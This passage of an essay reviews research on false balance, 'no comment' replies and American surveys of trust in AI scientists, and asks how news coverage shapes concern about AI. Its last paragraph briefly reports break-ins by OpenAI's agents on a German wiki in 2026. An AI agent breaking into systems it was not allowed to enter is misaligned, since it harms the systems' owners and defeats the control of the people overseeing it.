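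One possible remedy is to invite more experts from the majority. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments that tested this with 887 people in Germany. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three advocates of vaccination facing three opponents or five advocates facing one. The extra advocates made no detectable difference. A short written warning about false balance before the discussion did help, at least among the highly educated people who took part.

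Experts agree about vaccines but are divided about extinction from AI, so a reporter who quotes both sides on extinction has not misled readers. The experiments apply better to narrow questions on which AI researchers agree, such as whether Facebook's negotiating bots had invented a secret language that alarmed their makers.

### How people take silence

The first of the German experiments also comes close to testing what happens when an expert doesn't answer. Its participants were 101 psychology students. An opponent of vaccination questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. In some versions an advocate replied, and in others the advocates said nothing. The discussion made students less favourable to vaccination, but the drop was smaller when an advocate replied. The reply had a weaker and only marginally significant effect on students' intention to get vaccinated.

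This supports Fiona Fox's view that experts should respond to false claims. However, the students could see that experts were present and silent, while someone reading an article does not know that a professor ignored a reporter's email. The advocate also had strong evidence to offer, unlike an AI researcher asked about a company's secret test.

There is more research on how audiences interpret "no comment" from officials and companies. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *No Comment* (2026) surveyed 1,021 Americans aged 18 to 64 who follow the news at least weekly. When they see the phrase in a story, 39% suspect that the person or organisation is hiding something, 35% trust the official less, and 20% trust the story itself less. A quarter think it is a standard response that doesn't mean much.

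The Institute also showed all participants two television reports, one with a conventional "no comment" and one promising to update the story when the source replied. The second did slightly better. For example, 63% believed that its reporter had made a genuine effort to reach the source, against 59% for the first. Differences this small could be due to something else about the clips. Participants preferred a more thorough option, a link to a record of when and how the reporter had tried to contact the source. The record would show how long a source who "did not respond" had been given to reply.

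Silence seems to hurt an accused company about as much as arguing back. In five experiments described in Kellogg Insight's *The Sounds of Silence* (2010), people read about an invented corporate scandal, such as sexual harassment at a drinks company. They judged the company about equally harshly whether it was defensive or said "no comment", and more kindly if it promised to take the matter seriously. They also drank less of its bottled water after either of the first two replies. Executives had expected "no comment" to do better than a defensive answer. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), which reports two laboratory studies, suggests that silence does badly because the accused person neither denies guilt nor promises to do better, as they would in an apology.

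None of these studies is about AI or independent scientists. They suggest that OpenAI's first reply about the German wiki, that it could not "meaningfully respond", probably did little to help its reputation with the public. But they don't imply that people trust a professor less for declining to discuss someone else's model.

### Trust in AI scientists

Americans come across scientists mainly in the news and films, and many can't name a living one, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. Coverage therefore probably affects what they think of AI scientists.

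Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of 1,500 to 1,700 American adults to respond to 13 statements about scientists in a field and the science they do. The statements cover five qualities: whether the scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their science corrects its mistakes and benefits people. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means that people expect more of them. These are some of the averages:

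| Statement | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Americans rate AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but considerably less trustworthy. These ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although more people had started using AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of professors and others of Sam Altman, and the average combines their answers. Independent researchers might score higher in a survey that asked about them alone.

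Political views made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. Liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points higher for scientists in general in 2025 and 1.32 for climate scientists. So by early 2025, AI scientists had not become partisan figures in the way Ben Pace feared AI as a subject might, which is useful to anyone who wants to be heard by both parties.

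Walter and colleagues also examined which news outlets people used. Outlet use and ideology together accounted for 49% of the variation in views of climate science and 38% for science in general, but under 7% for AI in 2025. Coverage could still shape what people think of AI scientists, because the survey recorded which outlets people used, not what they had read about AI. If Fox News and the big newspapers described AI scientists in much the same way, their audiences would hold similar opinions even if those opinions came entirely from the news.

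*U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 7,066 American adults about scientists in general, conducted in autumn 2025. In the survey, 51% agreed that scientists act in the public's best interests, and 57% wanted them to take an active part in policy debates about science. But only 31% thought that scientists enjoy interacting with the public, and 41% thought that scientists value hearing views that might change their minds about the ethics of their research.

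The public may be underestimating scientists, much as land-grant faculty underestimate one another. Scientists might correct that impression by answering more reporters. But the survey gives no reason to think a newspaper quote would persuade people that scientists listen, because readers can't reply to a quote.

### News about AI and experience of it

Coverage and use of AI have both grown, so a poll that finds more concern than the year before doesn't show which caused the increase. Each can also increase the other, as newsrooms write more about AI when their readers use it, and some readers try it because of what they have read.

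The University of Wisconsin's other survey suggests how much people learn about AI for themselves. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about chatbots inventing facts. Of these, 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate". Almost three-quarters knew that AI could sound certain and still be wrong, which many of them could have learned without reading an article.

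People also encounter AI in their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey which found that about one in six American workers used AI for some of their work, and 32% expected it to reduce their job opportunities. Someone whose employer has just replaced half a translation team with AI can see the risk without hearing from an expert. News coverage still affects how people understand what they see, for instance whether they blame AI or a weak economy for a hiring freeze.

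In the Wisconsin survey, 49% rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale, but only 24% rated the risk to themselves that high. This might be because people learn about dangers to society from the news and judge their own prospects by experience. But people often think they are safer than everyone else, whatever the danger, which could also explain the gap. Among adults under 26, 57% saw a high risk to society, compared with 44% of those 65 and over, and the reason is equally unclear. Younger people may have used AI more, watched more alarming videos about it, or had more of their careers ahead of them.

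Experts and the public seem to worry about different things, which suggests that people don't simply absorb experts' priorities from the news. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 27%, followed by the centralisation of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of five countries in which 60% of the public were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. The percentages aren't comparable, because only the expert survey made people choose among risks, but the subjects differ.

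Experience may explain part of the gap. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that the public often disagrees with experts about the risks of technology but agrees with them much more about natural hazards such as hurricanes, especially where the danger is high. People in those places have seen hurricanes. Most people have seen how chatbots affect homework, but hardly anyone has seen an AI-assisted cyberattack.

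Nobody has experienced human extinction, so concern about it has to come from other people, through news, films, videos or friends. Coverage is therefore more likely to have caused this concern than to have caused worry about jobs. In July 2023, two months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, 70% of American voters agreed with its wording in a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. Without a poll from before the statement, we can't tell from that figure whether the scientists changed anyone's mind. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI then held steady at around 60% into 2025, despite the coverage in between.

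All these surveys predate the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026. If concern has risen since then, the news must have played a part, because few people saw what happened on the German wiki firsthand. But that news was mostly about what the agents had done, and it might have worried readers just as much without quotes from scientists.
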